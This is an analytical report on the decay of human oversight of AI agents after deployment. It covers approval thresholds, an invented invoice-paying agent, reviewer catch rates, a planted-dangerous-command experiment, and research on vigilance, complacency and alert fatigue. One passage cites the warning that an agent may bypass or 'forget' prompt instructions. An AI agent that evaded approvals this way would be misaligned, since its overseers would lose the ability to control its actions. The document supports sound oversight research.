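# Does human oversight of AI agents decay after deployment? Detecting outdated approval thresholds and weakening review

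## What is fixed when an AI agent is deployed, and what can drift afterwards?

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks by using tools, for example to run commands or make payments. Companies use agents to write software, answer customers, process documents and close IT tickets. Because an agent acts on other systems, a mistake can delete data or send money to the wrong account, so organisations commonly require a person to approve some actions. They decide before launch which actions need approval and who gives it. In the months after launch, almost all the circumstances surrounding that decision can change while the written rule stays the same.

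*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a loop in which a language model plans a step, acts through a tool, observes the result and plans again. Ordinary software around the model turns its output into actions, and can hold an action back until a person has answered. An organisation can also instruct the model to ask first, but this is weaker. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), recommends building approvals into the system where possible, because an agent may bypass or "forget" an instruction in its prompt.

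An approval threshold is the rule that determines which of an agent's actions need a person's approval. Escalation means sending a proposed action to a person, and the reviewer is the person who approves or rejects it. IMDA describes CodeBuddy, a coding agent from the Chinese company Tencent, in which the reviewer is the engineer using the agent. For example, the agent might propose a long command that copies a database, compresses the copy and files it under today's date. It shows a plain-language explanation beside the command, including that the original database will not be modified, and the engineer approves or rejects the command. Other approval steps may let the reviewer edit the agent's plan before it runs, or require a written justification for a high-risk decision.

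How much an agent is allowed to do alone is separate from how much it is able to do. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, treats autonomy as a design decision and sorts agents by the role left to the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. A very capable agent can still be required to ask before every step, so an approval threshold does not change when the model improves unless someone changes it.

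### How organisations set a threshold

The simplest threshold is a fixed sum of money above which an agent needs approval for a payment. For coding agents, the threshold mostly depends on the type of action. When Claude Code, from the AI developer Anthropic, runs with manual approvals, it can read files freely but needs approval to edit one or run a shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system). Another common test is whether an action can be reversed. IMDA suggests requiring approval before an agent permanently deletes data, sends a message or makes a payment. It also suggests requiring approval when an agent behaves unusually, such as by picking a delivery route twice as long as the median.

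Some organisations combine several tests in a risk score. Before Dayos, a Singapore software company, let an agent handle its internal IT tickets, it scored every type of ticket on how severe a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. Password resets and similar requests, 60% of tickets, went to the agent alone, with a sample audited every two weeks. For another 30%, such as failed connections between systems, the agent diagnosed the fault and an engineer signed off the repair. People kept the last 10%, which included security changes. Dayos says it will reconsider some of that last group as safeguards improve, so it treats at least one of its limits on the agent as provisional.

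Each of these lines reflects a view of how much harm is acceptable, which risk managers describe with the terms risk appetite and risk tolerance. *Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management* (2025), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), uses risk appetite for the kinds and amount of risk that an organisation will take on to reach its goals. The most senior leaders set it in broad terms. Risk tolerance is narrower and refers to the organisation's readiness to bear the risk that remains after precautions. For example, an appetite statement might be that email should work for the large majority of the day, and the matching tolerance that it must not fail for more than five minutes during core hours. In practice, risk tolerance is the amount of loss or harm of a given kind that an organisation is currently willing to accept, and it should be specific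 enough to check.

*Identifying and Estimating Cybersecurity Risk for Enterprise Risk Management* (Quinn, Ivy and colleagues, 2025) gives further pairs. In one, a university accepts the loss or theft of up to 10% of its students' laptops, but only if it bans sensitive data from them. If students start keeping sensitive files on the laptops, a 10% loss is no longer something the university agreed to accept.

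An approval threshold has conditions of the same sort, and usually nobody writes them down. Tolerance covers total harm over a period, while a threshold applies to one action at a time. To derive a threshold from its tolerance, an organisation has to assume how many actions there will be, how often the agent will get them wrong, how much harm a mistake does and how many mistakes the reviewer will stop. Quinn and colleagues calculate exposure to a risk as likelihood times impact and compare the result with tolerance, and the same calculation works for a threshold.

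### An agent that pays invoices

In an invented example, a company uses an AI agent to pay supplier invoices. The agent pays invoices of up to 1,000 euros without approval, and a named employee in the finance department approves larger ones. The company's risk tolerance is 10,000 euros a month in wrong payments, without subtracting any money it recovers. A payment is wrong if it is a duplicate, has the wrong amount or goes to the wrong account. For simplicity, the whole invoice counts as wrongly paid in each of these cases.

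At launch the company assumed the following:

- Volume: 500 invoices a month, of which 400 fall under the threshold and average 200 euros. The other 100 average 4,000 euros.
- Error rate: 5% of the payments that the agent proposes are wrong, whatever their size.
- Reviewer: the employee knows the suppliers, sees about five invoices each working day, has time to compare each with the original order, and stops four out of five wrong ones.

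On these assumptions, the agent makes 20 wrong small payments a month, worth 4,000 euros in total. Five of the 100 larger invoices are wrong, and the reviewer misses one, which adds another 4,000 euros. The total of 8,000 euros is within the tolerance, but without the reviewer it would be 24,000. The threshold of 1,000 euros therefore reasonably reflects what the company accepts, as long as the assumptions hold.

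One month of the reviewer's decisions looks like this:

| 100 escalated invoices | Approved | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Acceptable | 90 | 5 | 95 |
| Total | 91 | 9 | 100 |

The table gives four measures. The approval rate is the share of escalated actions that the reviewer approves, here 91 of 100, or 91%. The catch rate is the share of wrong or dangerous escalated actions that the reviewer rejects, here four of five, or 80%. The false alarm rate is the share of acceptable escalated actions that the reviewer rejects, here five of 95, or about 5%. Escaped errors are the wrong or dangerous actions that the reviewer approves, measured as a share of all reviewed actions, here one of 100, or 1%.

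Escaped errors depend on the agent as well as on the reviewer:

escaped errors = error rate × (1 − catch rate) = 5% × 20% = 1%

This figure excludes the 20 wrong payments below the threshold because nobody reviewed them. The company has to count this unreviewed harm separately.

The company's records contain only the bottom row of the table. Errors in approved invoices come to light later, if a supplier complains or an auditor checks, and some are never found. This makes the approval rate the easiest of the four measures to obtain and the easiest to misread. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of the agent's requests to take a single action but reject 39% of the plans it proposes. Anthropic interprets the 97% as a sign that many people approve by reflex, but acknowledges that most of the requests are probably for safe, routine commands.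 Both explanations could be true, and we can't distinguish between them from the approval rate alone.

### Four things that can change after launch

The agent and its tools can change after deployment. For example, the vendor may replace the model inside the invoice agent with one that misreads a certain layout of invoice. The error rate is then no longer 5%, and the company may not learn of it for weeks. An engineer may also give the agent a tool for updating suppliers' bank details. A threshold in euros does not cover that action because it has no amount, yet one wrong bank detail can misdirect every later payment to that supplier. A new model may also make far fewer mistakes than the old one.

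The volume and kind of work can change after deployment. As the company grows, the number of invoices above 1,000 euros rises from 100 to 300 a month, so a reviewer with the same working day has a third of the time for each. According to Reid and colleagues, oversight of a single agent depends on whether the reviewer can understand its decisions and keep up with their pace and volume. If the company starts buying abroad, the reviewer may also face unfamiliar suppliers and tax rules.

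An organisation's risk tolerance can change after deployment. For example, after a fraud elsewhere in the business, the board might decide to accept no more than 5,000 euros a month in wrong payments. The approval threshold would then be too loose, even though the agent and the reviewer perform just as before. Rittenberg and Martens (2012), in *Understanding and Communicating Risk Appetite*, write that appetite "cannot be set once and then left alone", and mention a chief executive who needed to raise it because profits looked likely to fall or stagnate. In *Framing Risk* (2023), a chapter of its framework for managing AI risk, NIST also expects tolerances to change as AI systems, policies and norms change.

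The rigour of review can drift after deployment. In the first weeks, the employee opens every invoice and compares it with the order. By the sixth month, they glance at the supplier's name and approve. No document has changed, but the catch rate has dropped. There is experimental evidence that this also happens when people review AI agents' actions. In a test by Anthropic, people blocked fewer dangerous commands the more requests they had already answered.

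Some of these changes are easy to date, because a model update comes with a release note and a new tolerance with a board decision. Growing workload and fading attention usually come with neither, so they are easier to miss. IMDA advises organisations to define events that trigger a fresh review of an agent, and suggests model updates, changes to tools or the business, degraded performance and new legal requirements. It does not list the reviewer's attention, which it covers separately through regular audits of human oversight.

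Drift is a gradual change that nobody explicitly decided on. Rigour can drift, and so can tolerance, if a finance department gets used to a higher level of loss. The threshold can also drift where users can loosen it. When Claude Code asks to run a shell command, the user can tell it not to ask again, which permanently approves that command in that project. Users can also write broader standing permissions into their settings. Anthropic found that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had done so, a share that was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Nearly all of them had written permissions broad enough to allow practically any command. Each user made a choice, but if an employer's developers did this one after another, the employer would end up with a different approval rule that it never chose.

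### When less checking is decay

Less review may be appropriate if the agent has improved. Checking takes time, and NIST warns that trying to remove all risk can be counterproductive because it draws effort away from more important risks. Oversight has decayed if escaped errors and unreviewed harm together have risen above the level the organisation accepts. Checking less is justified if they remain below that level and someone with the authority to reduce checking has chosen to do so.

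The invoice company shows how far apart the two can be. Volumes and amounts stay as they were at launch, and only the agent's error rate and the reviewer's catch rate change:

| Situation | Error rate | Catch rate | Wrong payments per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | 5% | 80% | 8,000 euros |
| Same agent, careless reviewer | 5% | 40% | 16,000 euros |
| Better agent, careless reviewer | 1% | 40% | 3,200 euros |
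| Better agent, no reviewer | 1% | none | 4,800 euros |

With the same agent and a careless reviewer, wrong payments exceed the tolerance of 10,000 euros by more than half, which means oversight has decayed. With the better agent, the company could abolish the approval step and still lose less than it did at launch. But these figures are averages, which are a poor guide to rare, large losses. One forged invoice for 60,000 euros would use up six months of tolerance in a day, so the company would probably want to keep a reviewer for the largest payments regardless of the averages in the table. Reid and colleagues take a similar view: an organisation may accept more failures and fewer controls where the potential harm is minor, but high stakes call for more controls.

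Organisations that deliberately relax human review tend to replace it with another safeguard. GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, let coding agents run some commands without asking each time, provided they ran inside a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits the damage a command can do. In August 2026 Anthropic began making an automated check the default in Claude Code for most individual and team subscribers, replacing constant requests for approval. It had found that the check stopped 89% of planted dangerous commands, while human testers stopped 13.6%. Anthropic was testing its own product, and it still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. But if the figures carry over to ordinary use, replacing human approvals with the check would reduce harm.

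The standard has to be a tolerance that someone set deliberately. Otherwise any lapse could be justified by the fact that it had continued, since an organisation that has put up with 16,000 euros a month for half a year has in some sense accepted that amount. Quinn and colleagues allow managers to permit a little more risk after a run of good results, but as a decision that someone makes and can later defend. Until the invoice company makes such a decision, its limit is still 10,000 euros.

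With the better agent and the careless reviewer, the company loses 3,200 euros a month, which is well within its tolerance, so by this test its oversight has not decayed. Yet nobody chose to halve the catch rate, and the low losses now depend almost entirely on the agent's low error rate. If the next model update brings the error rate back to 5%, wrong payments will immediately rise to 16,000 euros a month, even though the reviewer works exactly as before.

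## Does human review of AI agents get worse with time?

In the invoice example, the careless reviewer stopped two out of five wrong payments, down from four out of five at launch. It is hard to establish whether real reviewers of AI agents decline like this, partly because "over time" can mean different things. Attention can fade within one working session and recover by the next morning. Over hundreds of sessions, a person learns how an agent behaves and may supervise it differently. Over months, the agent, the workload and the team change too. So far, the evidence on how many dangerous actions reviewers catch comes from single sessions. For longer periods, researchers have mostly counted approvals, interruptions and comments, which don't show what reviewers missed.

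### Within one session

The most direct evidence is an August 2026 experiment in which Anthropic compared human approvals with Claude Code's automated check. Through a research vendor, the company hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study in a purpose-built environment, where they answered the agent's permission prompts. They knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one ordinary prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so nothing dangerous could run.

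Of the 1,053 testers, 143 rejected the command, a catch rate of 13.6%. The automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, and the remaining figures follow by subtraction:

| Dangerous commands | Check blocked | Check allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

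Testers also blocked the dangerous command less often later in a session. Those who saw it early blocked it about 17% of the time, while those who had already answered 50 or more prompts blocked it about 5% of the time. The automated check performed equally well throughout.

The catch rate fell by more than two-thirds, from 17% to 5%, but most of the failure was there from the start. Out of 100 dangerous commands, fresh testers would have approved about 83 and tired ones about 95. A company that guarded only against fatigue would still have reviewers who approved most dangerous commands.

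The decline itself is less certain than it looks. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the 17% and the 5% come from different people, and Anthropic does not report how many were in each group. Testers who reached 50 prompts may also have differed from the rest. For example, testers who read every command slowly would answer fewer prompts in the same time, leaving a larger share of fast clickers in the late group, so some of the gap could have existed before anyone got tired. A cleaner test would include only testers who complete 60 prompts and randomly assign each to see the dangerous command near the beginning or near the end.

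It is also unclear how well the 13.6% carries over to ordinary work. The testers had little to lose because the code was not theirs, and a developer whose own database is at stake might read more carefully. But the testers also knew they were being evaluated, which tends to make people more careful.

Results from a browser game suggest that the conditions of review matter a lot. In *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, Wauters (2026) analysed 409,000 decisions by players who approved or denied a coding agent's commands under a time limit. The average player caught about two-thirds of the threats, roughly five times the rate of Anthropic's testers. But players knew they were looking for threats, and about 34% of the commands they saw were threats. Many also blocked safe commands in the process. While 35% of players caught every threat, only 21% did so while blocking no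 more than one in five safe commands. A real reviewer may go weeks without seeing a dangerous command, so the game probably overstates how many threats people catch at work.

Anthropic's commercial interest is most relevant to the comparison with its own automated check, though the human testers' poor results also helped its case for changing the product. The experiment is still the best available evidence that the catch rate falls within a session, and some decline seems likely. The result applies most clearly to long runs of small, similar requests. It applies less clearly to the invoice reviewer, who sees about five invoices a day and would need two weeks to get through 50.

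### Over many sessions

For longer periods, the largest body of data comes from Claude Code users. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) compares users by how many sessions they had completed. Among users with fewer than 50 sessions, about 20% of sessions ran on full auto-approval, meaning the agent worked without any manual approval. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%.

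Interruptions also rose with experience. Users with around 10 sessions interrupted the agent in about 5% of turns, and experienced users did so in about 9%. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops because it has finished, has a question or has been interrupted by the user. Auto-approval is measured as a share of sessions and interruption as a share of turns, so we can't use these figures to tell whether the rise in interruptions offsets the rise in auto-approval.

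These figures may mean that people take less care as they get used to the agent. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 12 regular users of generative AI, one of whom recalled checking the system's work at first, then handing the work over once the system seemed to be doing well.

Anthropic favours another reading, that experienced users supervise differently. A new user who approves every step has little reason to interrupt, since they can object at the next prompt. An experienced user lets the agent run, watches, and steps in when something goes wrong. On this view, good oversight requires being able to intervene when it matters, and approving each action is only one way to achieve that. The August experiment gives this reading some indirect support. If people catch only about one dangerous command in seven when asked directly, switching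 the prompts off may remove less protection than it seems to.

But an interruption doesn't always mean the user caught an error. Anthropic had its model Claude sort a sample of 500,000 interruptions by cause. In 32%, the user was supplying missing technical context or a correction. In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in another 7% the user already had enough help to carry on alone. The common reasons listed don't include stopping a dangerous action, although some corrections may have had that effect. Unlike an approval step, an interruption may also come too late to stop the agent from deleting a file.

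Anthropic suggests that interruptions may also have risen because experienced users take on harder tasks, which need more human input. The product's default settings push new users towards approving each step, so part of the shift to auto-approval may come from users finding the settings they prefer. Anthropic also cautions that software is unusually easy to supervise, because users can run the code and see whether it works. Watching from a distance may catch fewer problems in fields where checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it.

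The most experienced users were also heavy users, who may have been keener on auto-approval from the start. The curves cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and the study came out on 18 February 2026, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by then had averaged about five a day. Finding out whether experience changed these users would require comparing their latest sessions with their own first 50.

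Less intervention can be appropriate when an agent has improved, as apparently happened inside Anthropic. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on employees' hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. However, Claude itself judged which sessions had succeeded, and a successful session can still contain a harmful action that nobody noticed.

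The February study shows that experienced users supervise agents differently from new users. Finding out whether they also let more harm through would require counting harmful actions at each level of experience.

### Why two approval rates do not make a trend

In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users approved 93% of permission prompts. In August, the company reported 97%. The apparent fall in rejections from 7% to 3% in less than five months does not necessarily mean that users had become less careful.

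The approval rate depends on the agent as much as on the reviewer:

approval rate = 1 − (error rate × catch rate + (1 − error rate) × false alarm rate)

With invented numbers, the same rise from 93% to 97% can come about in opposite ways:

| Situation | Error rate | Catch rate | False alarm rate | Approval rate | Escaped errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10% | 50% | 2% | 93% | 5% |
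| Better agent, same reviewer | 2% | 50% | 2% | 97% | 1% |
| Same agent, careless reviewer | 10% | 12% | 2% | 97% | 8.8% |

With the better agent, escaped errors fall by four-fifths. With the careless reviewer, they rise by three-quarters.

Anthropic gives no sample, period or exact definition for either published figure, so the two may not measure the same thing. The users were also changing, and their number doubled between January and mid-February 2026 alone. Among developers in general, the share using agents rose from 31% in 2025 to 59% in April 2026, according to two Stack Overflow surveys cited in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026). Newcomers may approve agents' actions more or less readily than existing users.

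The work also changed. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and found that the share spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19% between October 2025 and April 2026. Running and configuring software grew from 14% to 21%, and writing and data analysis together roughly doubled to 20%. Each kind of work produces a different mix of commands, and people reject some commands more often than others.

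Even the set of commands that reach a user changes over time. Standing permissions mostly remove prompts the user would have approved anyway, so the approval rate among the remaining prompts should fall. Users who switched to the automated check after March also stopped answering most prompts, and we don't know whether they had been careful or careless reviewers.

Finally, *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, suggests that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep work moving rather than growing trust. An approval rate of 97% is high enough to justify checking how carefully people review, but the rate alone can't show whether they are careless.

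### Over months

Very few studies follow the same reviewers of AI agents over months. Two papers do, both using the same 400 people, and a third study follows developers at a single company. None of them measures what share of problems the reviewers catch.

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) uses public records from GitHub, a site where developers share and review code. Agents there submit proposed sets of changes, called pull requests, and a person can approve each one, request changes or simply comment. The study covers 400 people who each reviewed at least 10 pull requests from agents during about seven months of 2025, for a total of 11,429 reviews. It compares the earlier half of each person's reviews with the later half.

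Approvals rose from 30.1% to 36.8% of reviews. (These rates are far below Claude Code's partly because many reviews on GitHub are comments without a verdict.) About 52% of the reviewers became more approving, 28% became less approving, and the rest stayed the same. Reviewers also left 22% fewer comments on specific lines of code, averaging 1.01 per review in the first tenth of their reviews and 0.79 in the last tenth.

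Yu and colleagues checked several explanations other than weaker review. The typical pull request did not get smaller, so the later ones were probably not much simpler. Reviewers had not become more lenient in general either. In January, they approved 31% of agents' pull requests and 38% of those written by people in the same projects. By June, they approved the agents' work about 10 percentage points more often, while approvals of human work had fallen. The researchers conclude that reviewers most likely got used to the agents and inspected their code less closely as the workload grew.

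Their data fit that account, but the agents could also have improved. All the main agents received updates during 2025, and the researchers had no measure of code quality. They treat the drop in comments as a sign of falling effort because a reviewer whose trust was justified would, they argue, approve more but inspect just as closely. But reviewers comment mostly on things they want changed, so better code would attract fewer comments even from someone who read every line. When the researchers split the results by agent, the rise in approvals was clear only for GitHub Copilot. For the other three it was small or absent, and there were too few reviewers to be sure.

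A follow-up study of the same reviewers gives a little more reason to doubt that they became less careful. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) examined the wording of about 10,000 comments and found no sign that they became shorter, vaguer or more repetitive, as one might expect if reviewers were paying less attention. The average comment was 17.6 words long at the beginning and 17.5 at the end, and it referred to specific code about as often. Reviewers wrote fewer comments, but the ones they wrote were as informative as before. The study again found a rise in approvals, which was gradual.

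The company study covers a longer period and shows a different change, in reviewers' workload. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software firm from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the firm's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling output with AI. By the end of the study, the firm attributed about 90% of pull requests to AI, and the total number of pull requests had roughly tripled. The number of reviewers had grown by only half, so each reviewer's load doubled.

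Over the study period, the share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share that received a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Part of that drop reflects the missing reviews, but comments also became rarer on the pull requests that people did review, falling from about 44% to 31%. The median reviewer kept writing comments on about three pull requests a month but roughly doubled the number they approved without comment. It looks as if reviewers had a fixed amount of time for careful review and approved the rest with less care.

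The decline in human review at the firm does not necessarily mean that oversight decayed. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes did not rise, and bug fixes were not unusually common after AI-written changes. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that such measures miss many defects and incidents. Some of the change was also deliberate. Automated review grew from about 19% of pull requests to 84%, and late in the period the firm began to let some changes through on automated approval. By the standard of accepted risk, less human review at this firm may have been justified, but nobody measured the harm well enough to be sure.

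Other evidence points towards more review. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, looked at agents' pull requests that developers had merged, or accepted into the code, in public projects. In mid-2025, over half were merged without any human review. By early 2026, that share had fallen towards 14%, about the same as for code written by people. This result is compatible with that of Yu and colleagues, although Agarwal and colleagues present the two as opposites. Agarwal and colleagues measured whether anyone reviewed a change, while Yu and colleagues measured how a person's reviews change with practice. A project could start reviewing everything while each review became more cursory. The periods also barely overlap, since the data on the 400 reviewers end in July 2025.

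For 40% of the agents' pull requests that Agarwal and colleagues analysed, the only person to examine the code was the developer who had set the agent to work. Agents' code got more independent review than human code if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, but less if they count as the author checking their own work.

### What can be inferred without longer studies

*The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026) surveyed the same developers twice, six months apart, and 77% gave identical ratings of their productivity both times. Such surveys are useful for tracking opinions, but they don't reliably show whether review is getting worse, because people who miss errors usually don't know it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes more direct measurements, such as tracking whether users disagree with an agent less often over time and planting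 known errors in its output. Repeating the planted-error test with the same reviewers over many months would show whether they catch fewer errors as time passes.

Until someone publishes such a study, the result for a single session can't simply be extended to months. If Anthropic's testers had come back every day for half a year, they might have started each morning at 17% and ended each afternoon at 5%. Their review would then have been poor throughout, but no worse in the sixth month than in the first. Or they might have started each morning a little lower than the last. Current evidence fits both possibilities. Shorter sessions would help with the daily decline, but not with one that builds up over months. Research on older kinds of automation makes a lasting decline plausible, though it involved different tasks and machines.

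An organisation shouldn't assume it knows its original catch rate, even on the first day. The invoice company assumed that its reviewer would stop 80% of wrong payments, and never tested this. Checking an invoice against an order is a different task from approving a shell command, and the reviewer may well be better at it than Anthropic's testers were at theirs. But if the true figure were 13.6%, wrong payments would come to about 21,000 euros a month, more than twice what the company tolerates, before any decay. If the company first measured the catch rate a year later and got a poor result, it couldn't tell whether the reviewer had become careless or had never caught much.

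## Why do careful reviewers and organisations become less careful?

Reviewers may approve a wrong payment because they are tired, because they trust the agent, or because their manager wants the queue cleared quickly. Tired reviewers can recover their attention overnight, but a lost skill may take months to rebuild, and a team that has got used to higher losses may never notice that they rose. Researchers have studied most of these causes for decades, but mainly in radar rooms, hospitals and the space programme rather than among people who review AI agents.

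### Long periods of watching

In 1943, the psychologist Norman Mackworth began to investigate why British airborne radar operators were missing German submarines (*Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, 2025). He had people watch a clock hand move in regular steps and report the rare occasions when it jumped too far. The sessions lasted over two hours, and even highly motivated people could not stay attentive that long without making mistakes, according to *Revisiting the Concept of Vigilance* (2022). *Wearable Sensor Fusion for Psychophysiological Arousal Recognition in Air Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the marked drop in detection came within the first 30 minutes.

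Psychologists call the decline in attention during a long task the vigilance decrement. Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, describe it as one of the most robust findings in cognitive psychology, but its cause is still debated. One theory is that people become less alert when little happens, and another is that sustained attention uses up mental resources.

*The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) explains that detection can fall in two ways, which researchers have tried to separate since the early 1960s. People may become less able to tell a target from a non-target, or they may start to demand more evidence before they report one. An invoice reviewer with the first problem no longer notices that a supplier's account number has changed, while a reviewer with the second notices but decides the change is probably fine. The catch rate falls either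 way, but a reviewer who demands more evidence will also reject fewer acceptable invoices.

In Mackworth's test, the jump of the clock hand was over in a moment, while an approval request stays on the screen until someone answers it. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* (2016) draws the same distinction between vigilance experiments and medical screening, where the image remains until the expert moves on. A brief lapse therefore matters less in an approval queue. The clock test more closely resembles the task of experienced Claude Code users who switch off approvals and watch the agent work, ready to interrupt. A dangerous command can run while they are looking away, so long sessions are probably riskier for them than for someone answering requests one at a time.

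### Trust in a system that is usually right

Automation complacency means checking a system less because it has usually been right. Even a well-rested person can be complacent, because their attention goes to something else. In a 1993 experiment, Raja Parasuraman and two colleagues had people steer a simulated aircraft and manage its fuel while an automated system monitored the engines. Participants missed far more of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant than when it kept changing. The difference disappeared when they only had to watch the system. In a 2010 review of the field, Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded that complacency appears mainly when other tasks compete for attention. They found that it affected experts as well as novices and that practice alone did not overcome it.

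Newer work with AI assistants is consistent with this. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) reports that people came to rely more on assistants that gave direct answers than on those that supported their own deliberation. This reliance made people worse at spotting even obvious errors when the assistant later gave wrong guidance. The article gives no error rates, so it is hard to judge how large the effect was.

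People who review AI agents probably become complacent in the same way, since most of them have other work to do. A developer answers permission requests while thinking about the next feature, and the invoice reviewer has the monthly accounts to close. An agent that has worked well for months also resembles the consistently reliable system that people in the 1993 experiment stopped watching.

### Errors that become rare

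A better agent makes fewer errors, and people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025) describes the original experiment on this effect, in which Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found that participants missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did.

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested whether radiologists miss more cancers when cancer is rare. Over nine months at a large hospital, they slipped 100 old mammograms, half of them showing cancer, into the normal work of 14 breast-imaging specialists. This raised the share of mammograms with cancer from about 0.3% to only about 1%. Six of the specialists later read the same 100 mammograms in a single laboratory session, where half the cases showed cancer. Radiologists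 missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% of the same ones in the laboratory. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six laboratory readers.

The clinic and the laboratory also differed in other ways. But Evans and colleagues point out that the radiologists should, if anything, have been more motivated in the clinic, where they believed the patients were real.

Reviewers seem to become less careful mainly because they demand more evidence before reporting a problem. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much more reluctant to report one, but their ability to tell targets from non-targets did not consistently change. Small studies tended to report the largest effects, which suggests publication bias, so the true average effect is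 probably somewhat smaller.

The shift was larger in experiments that told participants after every decision whether they had been right. A coding agent's user gets similar feedback when they approve a command, it runs, and nothing seems to break. This feedback is also misleading, because an unnoticed mistake looks like a success. The invoice reviewer gets less feedback, and it arrives late, which may offer some protection. In experiments where people sorted items into categories without feedback, they sometimes did the opposite and counted more borderline cases as the category became rarer. The invoice reviewer might likewise reject more acceptable invoices.

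Threats were common in Wauters's approval game, and the effect may help explain why its players caught a far larger share of them than Anthropic's testers did. But the players also knew they were looking for threats, so rarity can't explain the whole difference.

When an agent improves, fewer errors can escape even if reviewers catch a smaller share of them. In the mammogram study, cancers were about 50 times rarer in the clinic than in the laboratory, and radiologists missed 2.5 times as large a share of them. If the same happened with an agent's errors, escaped errors would still fall by 95%. The danger is that an organisation keeps using an old catch rate and so underestimates how many errors escape. Suppose the invoice agent's error rate falls from 5% to 0.5% and the reviewer's catch rate slips from 80% to 50%. Escaped errors drop from 1% to 0.25%, but a company that still assumes an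 80% catch rate will expect 0.1%.

### Repeated warnings

When doctors prescribe drugs electronically, warning boxes interrupt their work and can be dismissed with one click, much like the permission requests developers see. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) examined about 1.6 million alerts that 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City received between 2010 and mid-2013. Some alerts warned about drug interactions or allergies, and others reminded clinicians of recommended care, such as a vaccination.

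Clinicians who received more reminders accepted a smaller share of them. The acceptance rate was 30% lower for each additional reminder per visit, and 10% lower for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient. The number of patients a clinician saw made no difference. Once clinicians had dismissed a reminder, they dismissed later repeats of it 88% of the time.

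Ancker and colleagues also tested whether clinicians got used to an alert. They followed six new reminders for at least six months each and found no general decline. Only the flu vaccination reminder showed an early peak and then a fall, and patients who came in late in the season had often been vaccinated elsewhere. However, they cite another study in which responses to alerts about clinical trials fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. It is therefore unclear whether months of exposure alone do harm, but there is stronger evidence that excessive and repetitive alerts do.

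One possible explanation is probability matching, a tendency to act on a signal about as often as doing so is useful. If only a few warnings in a hundred matter, people learn to take only a few seriously. This would save time and might do little harm if they picked the ones that matter. Ancker and colleagues did not examine whether each dismissal was correct, and many dismissals of medical alerts are justified.

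People may also turn warnings off altogether. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* (2026) reviewed 48 studies that looked at alerts, and 30 reported mainly negative effects. In some hospitals, staff ignored alarms or deliberately disabled them. Claude Code users who grant standing permission for practically any command do much the same. The medical evidence suggests that, for agents, the number of requests per task and how many repeat earlier ones may matter more than how many months a person has been reviewing.

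### Skills that people stop practising

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation can weaken the skills it still depends on. The machine takes over routine work, so its operator gets less practice and knows less about what is happening. But the operator still has to step in when something unusual happens, which is when skill matters most. The invoice reviewer could lose the habit of matching invoices to orders, and then the ability to tell whether the agent has matched them correctly.

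The best-known recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors use a camera to look for precancerous growths called adenomas. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI system for finding polyps in late 2021. After that, the system was on for some examinations and off for others, depending on the date. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the introduction and the three months after it. The 19 doctors, who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after.

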